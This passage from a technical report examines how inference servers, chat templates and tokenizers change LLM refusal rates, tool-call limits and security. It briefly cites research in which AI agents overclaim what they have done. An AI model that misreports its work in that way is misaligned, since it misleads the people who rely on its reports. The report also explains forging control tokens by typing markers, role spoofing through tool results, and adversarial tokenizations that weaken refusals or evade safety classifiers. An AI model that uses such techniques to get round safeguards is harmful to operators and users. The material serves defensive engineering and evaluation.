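Banterhearts also reports that none of its 18 comparisons between set-ups met a 3-point equivalence margin, meaning that the data never ruled out a true difference of more than 3 points in the composite score. Failing this test does not show that a swap affects safety. vLLM and TGI failed it with Llama 3.2 1B even though their scores were only 0.3 points apart, because 468 prompts are too few to rule out a larger difference. After a correction for the number of comparisons, five of the 18 showed a statistically reliable difference. All five were between Ollama and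 one of the other two servers, and four involved Llama 3.2 1B.

### Comparing the two designs

Pape and colleagues fixed the template and found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusals held steady, while Banterhearts let the template vary and found that Llama 3.2 1B's refusals fell by almost half. The difference may not be due to the template alone, because the first model has 8 billion parameters and the second about 1.2 billion, and a larger model may refuse more reliably in any format.

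Banterhearts reports that the gap shrinks as model size increases. The composite score differs by about 24 points between Ollama and the other servers for Llama 3.2 1B and by 6 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Much of that drop comes from the plain requests, where the larger model's gap was in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the gaps on the other tests. On the jailbreak test, the largest gap fell only from 48 points to 37. These figures don't establish that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters would be safe from the problem.

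To find the cause, researchers could change only the template, keeping the server and weights the same, to measure the effect of format. They could then send the same finished text to both servers to measure the effect of everything else. Banterhearts proposes a follow-up on the template alone. In the meantime, it advises operators to compare the finished text from the old and new set-ups before they deploy. This comparison would directly expose a changed marker or a missing system message, and it requires no harmful prompts or judgement about what counts as a refusal.

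### Refusal and batch size

Even on one server with one template, refusals can change slightly with the number of requests in a batch, because batch size can affect rounding. Kadadekar tested the same three small models as Banterhearts, sending identical prompts in batches of 1 to 32 with greedy decoding. The two publications also name the same test sets and judge model, so they are probably not independent evidence.

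The batch conditions changed about 0.16% of results on safety prompts, or one test in 600. Automated scoring initially gave a rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.14% on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that refusal was especially fragile. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate is approximate because only one person did the review.

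The correction also matters for Banterhearts' results, which rely on the same kind of scoring. In that correction, nearly three-quarters of the apparent changes disappeared when somebody read the answers. The share may differ for a swap between servers, where the changes are far more numerous, and nobody has published a similar review of the Banterhearts answers.

Kadadekar's larger experiment, with 15 models and 127,224 scored answers, did not confirm that refusal is more fragile than other behaviour. Safety results changed about as often as other results (a ratio of 0.94). The rate ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models, and the method of safety training did not predict it. Scoring was entirely automated, so a review by hand might lower the rates here too. The changes were more often in the safer direction, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way.

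The best predictor of how often a model's safety results changed with batch size was how often its text changed at all (correlation 0.91). Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a model whose text never changes can't switch from refusing to complying. An operator can still use it by running harmless prompts at two batch sizes and counting the differences. Few differences suggest that refusals will be stable too.

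### Batch-invariant kernels

To test whether rounding was the cause, Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first experiment and ran them again on vLLM 0.19.1. With standard kernels, the results for 22 of the 55 changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, no results changed, and neither did the wording of any answer. Only the kernels differed, so the order of arithmetic explains the changes on this server and these prompts.

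All 55 prompts had already changed once, so the result of 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts change. The experiment covered one type of GPU and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar did not test larger models spread across several GPUs or answers generated with random sampling.

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's behavior consistent across batch sizes, but the model can still comply with harmful requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help forge a prescription when it handles the request alone but complies when the request is in a batch of eight. With batch-invariant kernels, it will either refuse both times or comply both times. The result of a safety test run on a quiet server will then also hold for a busy one, provided the rest of the set-up is the same.

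### Does it matter whose requests share the batch?

The content of the other requests in a batch might matter as well as their number. If so, one user could make another user's chatbot less safe without seeing the conversation. Kadadekar tested this with 14,250 answers under five mixes of neighbouring requests, in batches of eight. The test used vLLM's continuous batching, in which requests join a batch as they arrive and leave as they finish.

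The mix had no detectable overall effect, but the experiment could only detect differences of about 4.7 points or more. That is roughly 30 times the corrected rate for batch size, so an effect as small as that would have gone unnoticed. The server's records confirmed that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If requests ran separately in many of the other cases, the experiment would have underestimated any effect.

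Of the 31 cases in which the result changed between safe and unsafe, 28 changed to unsafe, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. But 31 cases are few, automated scoring can misread an answer, and changes in the 15-model experiment leaned towards the safe answer. Kadadekar concludes that the finding is worth monitoring but does not justify separating users' requests by content.

### Hosted models with the same name

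Many developers never choose an inference server because they send requests to a hosting provider, or to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several providers. A provider can use its own server, compression, system prompt and filters, and can change any of them while the model's name stays the same. If two routes to the same model lead to different refusals, the developer can't tell from outside which of these caused the difference.

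Measurements of other behaviour suggest that the provider can matter a great deal. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents claim more than they have done. In one scenario, the same DeepSeek model had an overclaiming rate of 61% on one provider and 42% on another. The comparison used only ten runs per scenario on each provider, but the researchers considered such differences large enough to call their pooled figures a mixture of providers rather than a clean measure of the model.

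This problem has already affected a published safety result. According to *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…*, a July 2026 LessWrong forum post, a blogger re-examined a 2025 paper by Arun Jose about models whose written reasoning is hard to read. Providers that apparently used the same precision gave answers of very different quality and legibility. Jose accepted that the results "were contaminated by bad inference setups". The post adds that a larger sample may not help, because a router doesn't pick providers at random. If a provider goes down between two experiments, the router sends requests elsewhere, and the second experiment may test a different system from the first.

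Pape and colleagues advise researchers who use hosted models to record the provider, the date and all settings, to repeat important tests, and to treat the results as valid only for that time. Providers' documentation often doesn't supply the missing details. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None published enough for an outsider to fully link a safety evaluation to the system that answers users.

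Even a developer's own services can moderate requests differently. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through their websites and their APIs, and found systematic differences in moderation. Such differences can come from separate filters rather than the model's own refusals.

### How large and how general is the effect?

Changing the batch size changed whether the model refused in about one test in 600, for the three models where somebody checked the answers. If a service received 100,000 requests a day that resembled the test prompts, about 160 would get a different result.

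Changing the server while keeping the prompt text constant made no real difference to a model that refused reliably, but it changed a weak one's refusal rate by 8.9 points. Drops of 30 points or more appear only in the Banterhearts comparison, where the package changed along with the server. These drops are too large to dismiss as chance, but their true size is unclear because the scoring is uncertain, and they come from only two models, both from the Llama 3.2 family. None of these refusal tests on known servers swapped servers for a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so operators can't use them to predict how today's largest open models will behave.

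A good score on the old server is weak evidence of a good score on the new one, since Llama 3.2 1B refused 98.3% of the jailbreak prompts on one set-up and half of them on another. All three of Banterhearts' models refused fewer jailbreak prompts on vLLM and TGI than on Ollama, but plain requests showed no consistent pattern. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused at least 98% of plain requests in every set-up, so an operator who tested only those would have missed a fall from 71.7% to 45.8% on the jailbreak test.

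## Which protections belong to the developer's own service and not to the downloaded model?

A model learns to refuse in training, so refusal comes with the weights, though a new server or template can weaken it. A developer's hosted service can also include protections in separate software, which people who download the model don't get. The best-documented example concerns the tool calls of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

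### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 through its own service and also publishes the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the service's results by running the downloaded model on vLLM 0.11.0. The engineer used Moonshot's public test of 4,000 requests. A tool call counted as valid if software could read it and it matched the schema, which is the application's description of a tool and its arguments.

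Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. In the first vLLM run, only 248 responses ended in a tool call, and 218 of those calls were valid. The engineer traced the failures to three faults.

The first fault removed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template code adds this marker when the server passes it a particular option, but the code accepted that option through a catch-all instead of listing it by name. As a security precaution, vLLM passes only options that the code names, so it dropped this one without an error. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply.

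To find the cause, the engineer ran Kimi's template code separately and sent the finished text to a vLLM endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights and the calculation were sound. Moonshot fixed the model package by naming the option explicitly. The engineer also proposed changing vLLM to let standard template options through the catch-all.

The second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. A model that calls a tool often writes nothing else, so the application stores the message with empty text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list as code, brackets included, inside the model's earlier message in the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

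The third fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 gives each tool call an identifier such as "functions.search:2", which contains a fixed word, the tool's name and a number. Some conversations in the test contained older identifiers without the fixed word, such as "search:0", and the model sometimes imitated them. vLLM's parser used the full stop to locate the tool's name. When there was no full stop, the parser failed and discarded the whole call, even if the rest of it was correct.

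Moonshot's service avoids this problem by rewriting old identifiers before passing them to the model. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the service itself had generated short identifiers. An operator who moves stored conversations from the service to a private server may therefore copy the identifiers that cause the problem without the software that rewrites them. Moonshot advises operators to rewrite these identifiers in the same way.

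### Results after the repairs

The engineer repeated the test with Moonshot's corrected package.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The post's results table lists 1,325 attempted calls, of which 1,007 were valid and 318 invalid. Its text gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls, for a total of 1,287, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

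The repaired set-up called tools at about the right times. When the model on vLLM called a tool, Moonshot's service had done so for the same request in 81.96% of cases (precision). When the service had called a tool, the model on vLLM did too in 85.24% of cases (recall). Together these give an F1 score of 83.57%. Sampling is random, so the service's own results also vary between runs. When Moonshot AI tested its service several times, the average score was 84% and the lowest 82.71%.

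Only 76% of the model's tool calls fitted the schema, compared with 100% on the developer's service. Invalid calls had increased more than tenfold since the first run because the model was now calling tools far more often. Valid calls had also increased greatly, so an operator who counted only those would have seen an improvement.

### The Enforcer and constrained decoding

Some of the invalid calls named tools that the request had not declared. In one example, the model tried to call an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. The post doesn't give the number of such calls. Other invalid calls may have named a declared tool but given it the wrong arguments.

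According to vLLM, Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have. The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the server may choose. A set of rules, called a grammar, determines which tokens can follow what the model has already written, and the server gives every other token a probability of zero.

Suppose a request declares only the function get_weather, but the conversation contains an earlier call to a function that deletes files. When the model starts a tool call, it gives "delete" a probability of 60% and "get" 30%. Under greedy decoding, an unconstrained server picks "delete". A server that allows only declared function names excludes "delete", however probable it is, and picks "get", the only permitted start.

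The example also shows that constrained decoding can produce a call that follows every rule but is still wrong. The model was about to delete a file and requested the weather instead. In a test by the contributor Seven-Streams (2026) on 400 function-calling problems with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, constrained decoding raised the share of calls that fitted the schema from 91.34% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose from 81.55% to only 90.75%.

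### Why the tool limits belonged to the service

On Moonshot's service, the Enforcer limited Kimi K2 to declared tools. The weights alone didn't impose that limit. A customer who tested the model through the service would never have seen it call an undeclared tool, and could reasonably have concluded that it didn't do so, but the same model did make such calls on vLLM 0.11.0.

The consequences depend on the application. For example, an office assistant might offer a file-deletion tool while an administrator is logged in and remove it from the tool list when an ordinary employee takes over the conversation. The model could not call that tool for the employee on Moonshot's service, but it might on vLLM 0.11.0, and the application would then delete the file unless it checked the call against its current list.

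Unlike the missing Enforcer, the three faults that the engineer repaired mostly stopped the model from doing things it should have done, and users tend to notice when an assistant never looks anything up. Moonshot could fix two of them by publishing a corrected template, and every operator who downloaded the new package got the fix. A template can't provide the Enforcer's protection, because the Enforcer acts while the server is choosing tokens, after the template has been applied. vLLM's strict parser didn't provide it either, because it checked the format of an identifier but not whether the tool was on the list.

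The first fault, a missing marker, could also have affected security by weakening refusal. The test counted only tool calls, so its results don't show whether this happened.

Five outside hosts also reached 100% valid calls in Moonshot AI's results from 15 November 2025 for the same version of Kimi K2. Four others scored between 71.96% and 72.86%, close to vLLM's 76.00% and SGLang's 73.13%. The results don't include the hosts' configurations, but the first five may have added their own constrained decoding, and the other four may have run ordinary open-source servers.

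A host whose calls were all valid could still behave wrongly in other ways. Every call from the host Groq was valid, but its F1 score was 69.52%, well below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. A host's score could also differ between models. DeepInfra scored 100% with this version of Kimi K2 but 86.91% with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot tested on the same date.

Calls to undeclared tools also occurred outside this test. In September 2025, the vLLM contributor Hanchenli (2025) reported that, in its reasoning, a model sometimes wrote calls to functions that nobody had provided. The proposed remedy was again to constrain the output to the available functions.

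### Have vLLM and SGLang added an equivalent?

vLLM now has a comparable protection, but for most requests the application has to ask for it. The request field for this, called "strict", comes from OpenAI's service. If an application sets it to true, OpenAI guarantees that the arguments of a call fit the tool's schema, even when the model decides for itself whether to call a tool.

For a time, according to an earlier edition of its manual, vLLM accepted this field "to avoid breaking clients that set it" but ignored it during decoding. An application that moved from OpenAI's service to vLLM could keep sending the same requests and receiving tool calls in the same form, but it no longer had the guarantee. The developer got no error or warning about this, and would find it in the manual only by looking up the field.

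vLLM's developers merged strict tool calling for more models on 4 May 2026. It was off by default, and notes on the change from the end of May name only the parsers for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Coder as using it. The update also damaged an existing feature. A reviewer of Seven-Streams' change pointed out that Qwen3-Coder no longer handled requests that require a tool call correctly. An operator could therefore have installed an update that added one guarantee and lost another.

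In a separate problem that month, vLLM could constrain Kimi K2's output to a general JSON format when an application forced the model to call a tool, although Kimi K2 uses its own format for tool calls. alexeldeib (2026) reported that Kimi's parser might then fail to recognize the call. A grammar that enforces the wrong format can therefore make a model's tool calls less reliable than using no grammar.

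By late August 2026, vLLM had switched strict tool calling on by default, but the source code it published in November still applies it to an ordinary request only if the request marks at least one tool as strict. One marked tool restricts the names in every tool call for that request but leaves the arguments of unmarked tools unconstrained. An operator can also make the whole server stricter, so that it constrains the arguments of every tool. The protection still depends on the model's parser, so an operator who runs Kimi K2 can't assume that marking a tool as strict restores what the Enforcer did.

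Even where vLLM does apply a grammar, the rules differ between models. The source code has separate rules for Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, and for a model format called HYV4. If a payment tool requires an amount and an account number, the Kimi K3 grammar requires at least one argument but doesn't check that both are there. The HYV4 grammar requires both but accepts any text as their values, so a model could give "soon" as the amount. Both grammars limit the model to declared tools, so an operator who changes only the model may keep that limit but get different checks on the arguments.

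vLLM's launch announcement, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), states that the server constrains the structured parts of the model's output during decoding. It doesn't mention that an ordinary request needs a strict tool for this, so a reader could easily expect more protection than the server provides. In one respect, Kimi K3 is safer to misconfigure than earlier models were. If an application demands a particular function and the operator has switched strict tool calling off, vLLM returns an error that names the missing setting, so the application's developer learns about the problem at once.

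SGLang's documentation from November 2026 describes grammars for requests that demand a tool call or name a function. SGLang also has a filter, on by default, that discards calls to undeclared tools after the model has written them. Like the Enforcer, the filter keeps these calls from reaching the application, but it acts too late to steer the model towards a permitted tool. The user may then get an answer without the expected action. An operator can turn the filter off with a single setting.

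On SGLang, the filter protects an application that never marks its tools as strict. If the operator switches to vLLM with default settings, the same requests run without a grammar, and a call to an undeclared tool may reach the application. Ordinary conversations would look the same on both servers.

The protection can also come from software in front of the server. NVIDIA's Dynamo forwards requests to servers such as vLLM and SGLang and can add the grammar itself. By default, Dynamo currently makes ordinary requests eligible for this even if no tool is strict. An older policy, still available as a setting, is closer to vLLM's. An operator who removes Dynamo could lose the tool limits without changing the model, the server or the application.

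A call can also be cut short and still pass schema validation. SGLang warns that this can happen, for instance, when text inside an argument matches a sequence the application uses as a stop signal. If the argument is a folder to delete, the shortened version might name a different folder. Neither a grammar nor a check of the tool's name would catch the mistake, because the tool is on the list and the argument is valid text.

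### Other safeguards in a hosted service

Moonshot's service also controls how customers run its models. After users reported unexpectedly poor benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot found that many were using the wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the service now fixes the temperature at 1.0 in thinking mode and top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, at 0.95. The service also checks that applications correctly return the model's earlier reasoning.

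These measures protect quality more than security, but they affect how to interpret a safety test. A tester who uses the service in thinking mode always tests the model at Moonshot's settings. The same model on a private server may run at other settings, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model refuses requests there.

Moderation filters and default system prompts are also not part of the weights, so an operator who wants to know what the downloaded model will refuse has to test it on the server that will run it, with the system prompt it will receive.

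## When does a user's text turn into a control token?

Control tokens can keep the system prompt separate from the user's words only if users can't produce them. Suppose a user of the pirate chatbot types the marker that opens a system message, followed by a new instruction. The tokenizer may encode the marker as ordinary text, or it may replace it with the reserved number that marks the start of a genuine system message. In the second case, the model receives two system messages, and nothing in the numbers shows that the user wrote one of them.

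### The tokenizer call decides

The program that calls the tokenizer determines which of these readings applies, often without its developer knowing there is a choice. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew attention to the problem in August 2024 in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. Willison (2024), in a note with the same title, demonstrated it on Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, whose vocabulary reserves number 32001 for the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By default, the tokenizer turned the marker's characters into that one number, but changing one option made it produce six unreserved numbers instead.

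The two forms look the same to a person, but the model learned them from different examples. In its chat training, the reserved number appeared where an assistant's turn began. The six fragments also occur in ordinary text, such as computer code. The reserved number therefore signals a new turn to the model, while the fragments look more like a quoted marker.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has another option with a confusingly similar name, `add_special_tokens`. It controls whether the tokenizer adds tokens of its own, such as the beginning-of-sequence token that Ollama duplicated. Turning it off does not stop the tokenizer from recognizing markers in the text. In Karpathy's example, a single call to the Llama 3 tokenizer with default settings put a start token in front of the text and also converted a marker inside the text into a real end-of-text token.

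### Defaults in four libraries

The table compares what four widely used libraries do when a piece of text contains the characters of a control token.

| Library | Default result | How the caller can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, version 5 | The marker becomes a control token. | Setting `split_special_tokens` to true breaks it into ordinary fragments. |
| llama.cpp, address for tokenizing text | The marker becomes a control token. | Setting `parse_special` to false makes it plain text. |
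| tiktoken, from OpenAI | The library raises an error. | The caller can accept chosen markers as control tokens, or switch off the error and get plain text. |
| mistral-common, from Mistral AI | The marker stays ordinary text. | The caller gets a control token's number from a separate function. |

If a developer replaces tiktoken with Transformers and keeps the default settings, a marker typed in a user's message becomes a control token instead of raising an error that the developer could log and investigate. Messages without markers don't reveal the difference.

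Version 5 of Transformers did not change this default. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, list tokenization among the significant changes in the first major release in five years. But according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the current manual page, `split_special_tokens` is still false by default in both versions of the tokenizer code, one in Python and one in Rust. The option has existed since August 2023.

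Hugging Face changed its manual's explanation of special tokens. *Utilities for Tokenizers*, an older page, describes listing additional special tokens as a way to make sure the tokenizer doesn't split them. The current page calls them extra special tokens and explains that listing them lets the software leave them out of the text it shows to users. A developer who reads only the new explanation could easily conclude that the list affects the output and has nothing to do with what users type.

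Turning on `split_special_tokens` doesn't split every marker either. A tokenizer file records whether each added token is special, and the option splits only the special ones. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested the option on the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. The researchers encoded the text of every added token with the option on and off. Some of the tokens that structure tool calls stayed whole with the option on, because the tokenizer files did not declare them special. In four models, a marker for a role such as system or user stayed whole for the same reason.

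Four models out of 400 is only 1%, but the researchers describe their count as a lower bound because they left out tokens that the template writes anyway. An attacker who put one of those tokens inside a tool's result would still create a boundary in the wrong place. An operator who changes only the model can therefore lose some of the option's protection while leaving it on, depending on one field in the new tokenizer file, which a redistributor can also edit.

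Developers can also change the field by accident. When they add extra special tokens in Transformers, the new list replaces the old one by default. According to Hugging Face's manual, the old tokens stay in the vocabulary and the tokenizer still won't split them, but they no longer count as special. The results from the 400 models suggest that this can affect how input is processed, because `split_special_tokens` misses tokens without the special label. The manual, however, says the change affects only which tokens are hidden when the software turns numbers back into text. A developer who adds one new marker may therefore stop `split_special_tokens` from splitting several older ones.

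In July 2025, *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint* (IsaacDynamo, 2025) gave llama.cpp's `/tokenize` endpoint an option to treat markers as plain text, but left parsing on by default. The program's command-line tokenizer also parses control tokens by default, according to the manual distributed by Debian. These defaults are convenient for a developer inspecting a finished prompt, where markers are supposed to become control tokens, but they are the wrong choice for text from a user.

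Many developers use a tokenizer only through other code, which may have its own default. MaxText, a library for training language models, uses tiktoken but turns off its error, so markers become ordinary text. Torchtune, a training library from PyTorch, does the same, and according to a comment in its code, developers should therefore pass it only text without special tokens. Both libraries keep the user's text separate from control tokens, but a developer who relied on the error to detect attempted attacks would stop receiving it after switching to either one.

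### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Karpathy compared the parsing of typed markers with SQL injection, an old attack on websites whose databases take commands as text in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting the customer's name into a ready-made command. A customer who enters a name followed by their own command may get the database to run both, and the second could delete the table of orders. Karpathy argued that user input is untrusted data in both cases, and that tokenizer defaults make it very easy to treat it as control tokens instead.

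The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The website sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before filling the slot, so it treats the name as data whatever the name contains.

Among the four libraries, mistral-common comes closest to this. According to Mistral AI, it converts the request directly to numbers, tokenizing each message separately and then placing the numbers of the control tokens around the result. In an example from Mistral AI's *Tokenizers*, a user's message says "Hello, how are you?" and the library returns nine numbers. The first is 1, which marks the beginning of the sequence. Next are a 3, which opens the user's message, six numbers for the greeting, and a 4, which closes the message. If the greeting contained the text of a control token, there would be more numbers in the middle, but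 none of them would be 3 or 4.

The library's functions are divided the same way. In Mistral AI's *mistral_common.tokens.tokenizers.base*, the basic function for encoding text takes the text and two settings, one for adding a start token and one for an end token. It has no setting for parsing markers, so a developer can't turn parsing on by mistake.

As Mistral AI points out, Transformers builds the prompt as a single string before tokenizing it, so its tokenizer can't distinguish genuine control tokens from identical text typed by a user. If the tokenizer parses special tokens, it converts both into control tokens. If `split_special_tokens` is on, it splits both into ordinary text, including the markers the model needs. To use that option safely, a program has to encode the user's text separately and insert the control tokens itself.

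This casts doubt on a recommendation in Willison's note. Willison expected that the Transformers function for applying chat templates would handle typed markers correctly, but asked for confirmation. A function can't handle them correctly if it joins everything into one string and tokenizes it with the default settings.

If an operator switches a Mistral model on vLLM to Hugging Face's format, the template prints the markers as text, and the tokenizer has to recognize them in that text. Users could therefore produce control tokens by typing the markers, unless the server takes further precautions. A greeting would normally produce the same token IDs in both formats, so tests with ordinary messages wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer can also make a mistake within Mistral's format by encoding chats with the plain encoding function, which, according to a comment in vLLM's code, is for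 continuing a text and should never be used for chat.

llama.cpp's template engine uses origin labels to mark text that comes from the user, which is another way to get the effect of a parameterised query. According to a llama.cpp source file, merged text keeps the label only if every piece had it. A template that merged the user's words with its own text would therefore remove the label from the user's words.

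The completion endpoint of llama.cpp's server accepts a list that mixes token IDs with pieces of text, so a program that bypasses the template can send the control tokens as IDs and the user's message as text. This keeps them separate only if the server tokenizes the text without turning markers in it into control tokens.

Unlike an SQL database, which never executes the customer's name in a parameterised query, a language model reads all of its input, and any of it can influence the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes tool results that contain imitation markers. The tokenizer correctly handles them as ordinary text, yet the model often treats what follows as a message from the user, especially if it is worded like a plausible request. Text separation is therefore a narrower property than resistance to prompt injection. It guarantees that the user's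 text has not become a control token, but not that the model will treat imitation markers differently from real ones.

Sometimes no control token separates the operator's instructions from the user's words. By default, the second and third versions of Mistral's tokenizer put the system prompt at the start of the last user message, followed by a blank line. This leaves no boundary token for the user to forge, but the model has to judge from the wording alone where the instructions end. Later versions have control tokens for the beginning and end of a system prompt.

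SQL injection also has a more predictable result than a forged control token. A database executes customer text that it parses as a command, whereas a forged token only makes some answers more likely. So a marker that an operator types may have become a control token even if the chatbot ignores it. The operator can find out for certain by checking the token IDs.

### Typed markers that crashed servers

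Misreading typed text as a control token can also crash an inference server. Models that accept images use a placeholder token to mark where each image belongs. According to OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, vLLM also recognized these placeholders when a user typed them in a message without an image. To calculate token positions, the server looked up the missing image's dimensions and found an empty list. It didn't handle the resulting error, so the process running the model could stop.

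The flaw, CVE-2026-44222, affects models whose image or video handling depends on this lookup, in vLLM versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. Its severity rating lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, so an attacker could interrupt the service but not read or alter data. The entry describes the prompts as needing no authentication, which conflicts with its severity rating for an attacker who has at least basic access.

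The entry, published on 12 May 2026, doesn't explain how the fix works. Version 0.20.0 may prevent typed placeholders from becoming control tokens, or it may only handle the missing image without crashing. An operator can't conclude from the fix that vLLM now treats other typed markers as plain text.

The affected range includes vLLM 0.10.2, 0.11.0 and 0.19.1, the versions used for the earlier sections' measurements of accuracy, tool calls and batch size. An operator who stays on a tested version to keep the model's behaviour constant is still exposed to that version's flaws. Updating removes the crash but requires the operator to repeat the refusal and tool-call tests.

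Other servers have had related problems. Black Hat Europe's *Token Injection* (2025), a security conference talk abstract, reports that a single prompt consisting only of control tokens could cause errors that the server did not catch, some while looking up the model's internal representation of each token and others during GPU calculations. The speakers confirmed effects on vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, TGI and MLX, and on hosted platforms including Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and OpenRouter. The attack used the normal input and required no authentication.

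The abstract gives no version numbers and doesn't match the effects to individual products, so operators can't use it to choose the safest server. Still, faults in six programs suggest a weakness in the common design, in which software combines user text with control structure and then tokenizes the result. The speakers also report interrupted chats and "context pollution", in which the injected tokens affect the conversation the model receives. Operators are more likely to overlook those effects than a crash, because the server keeps running.

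### Turning tokens into text and back

Turning tokens into text and then tokenizing that text again may produce different tokens. The six fragments from Willison's example turn back into the marker's exact text. If another program then tokenizes that text with the default settings, it gets control token 32001, even though the first program correctly encoded the user's input as harmless text.

A user's text can turn into a control token in an ordinary chat, because applications usually store conversations as text and send the earlier messages again with each new one. A filter between the application and the server might also decode a prompt to inspect it and then encode it again. Every program that tokenizes the text has to treat typed markers as ordinary text, because a single program that parses them as control tokens undoes the protection.

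The opposite can happen with mistral-common. Since version 1.10.0, it leaves out control tokens by default when it turns numbers into text. The nine numbers in Mistral AI's example would become only the greeting, and tokenizing that greeting would not restore the numbers that mark it as a user's message. This default loses the message's structure, but it doesn't let a user create control tokens.

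The tokens for an ordinary word can change too. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. If a program converts that second pair to text and tokenizes the text again, it gets "p" and "enguin".

Different token IDs can stand for the same text. In Gemma 2, for example, 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter q. The tokenizer encodes the letter as only one of them, so a sequence that contains the other changes when it is decoded and re-encoded. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same text in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. These figures count pairs rather than tokens, and ten tokens with the same text make 45 pairs.

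Geh and colleagues found that models still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways, but are more likely to comply with harmful requests tokenized like this. They suggest that models learn to understand unusual tokenizations from the vast amount of text in early training, while the much smaller safety training covers little beyond the standard ones.

A server can convert all input to text and tokenize it again, which replaces unusual splits with standard ones. Geh and colleagues note that this would solve the problem completely only if every token had unique text, but Gemma 2 has two tokens for "q". A service can also accept only text rather than token IDs, but some users need to send IDs, for example to train a model further. An operator who moves from a text-only service to a server that accepts token IDs, as llama.cpp's completion endpoint does, loses that restriction unless something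 in front of the server enforces it.

The type of tokenizer can also affect the robustness of a safety classifier, a separate model that screens text for attacks or abuse. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found this effect in a comparison of nine classifiers across three types of tokenizer. Replacing the classifier can therefore change how easily an attacker gets past it.

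## Can a model file run code on the server, or one user's request affect another's?

A typed control token can change what the model reads, but it doesn't run a program on the host. A chat template might, because it is a program. It usually comes with the model, so an operator who downloads a model and starts a chat is running code that a stranger wrote. What that code can reach depends on the template engine and how the inference server sets it up.

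### What a template sandbox forbids

A chat template only has to loop over the messages, check the role of each and join pieces of text. The original Jinja2 engine runs templates in Python, where objects have attributes that expose their internals. An ordinary Jinja2 environment lets a template follow these attributes, potentially reaching parts of Python that open files or start other programs. This is acceptable when an application's developers write its templates, but not when a template arrives in a downloaded file.

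Jinja2 has a sandbox for templates from untrusted sources, which checks what a template tries to read and call. According to the manual page Jinja's *Sandbox*, it blocks Python's internal attributes and any attribute whose name starts with an underscore by default. In the manual's example, a template can call a harmless function, but a second template gets a security error when it tries to read that function's compiled code. A stricter version, the immutable sandbox, also prevents templates from changing the lists and dictionaries they work with.

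A template that builds its text by adding items to a list would therefore fail in the immutable sandbox. An operator who moves a model from an ordinary environment to a sandboxed one may see an error and have to repair the template. Moving a model the other way removes containment without causing such errors, because the ordinary environment allows everything the sandbox allows.

The choice of template engine also affects how well a malicious template is contained, although NobodyWho mentioned only speed when comparing the Python, C++ and Rust engines. An attack that depends on Python's internals won't work in an engine written in C++ or Rust, though such an engine can have flaws of its own.

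### Three public cases

One of the three template flaws that the press has grouped together differs from the other two in both cause and effect. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Software | Where the template comes from | What it can do | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-34359 | llama-cpp-python | The model file | Run code on the host | 9.6 | 0.2.72 |
| CVE-2025-61620 | vLLM | A user's request | Use up processor time and memory | 6.5 | 0.11.0 |
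| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | The model file | Run code on the host | 9.8 | 0.5.11 |

The package llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package read the chat template from a GGUF file's metadata when loading the model, then ran the template in an ordinary Jinja2 environment each time it built a prompt. The flaw was in the package's Python code and affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. The Hacker News describes the flaw as patched, but in April 2026 GitLab's entry still listed no available solution. An operator who relied on that entry might have looked for a workaround instead of installing the update.

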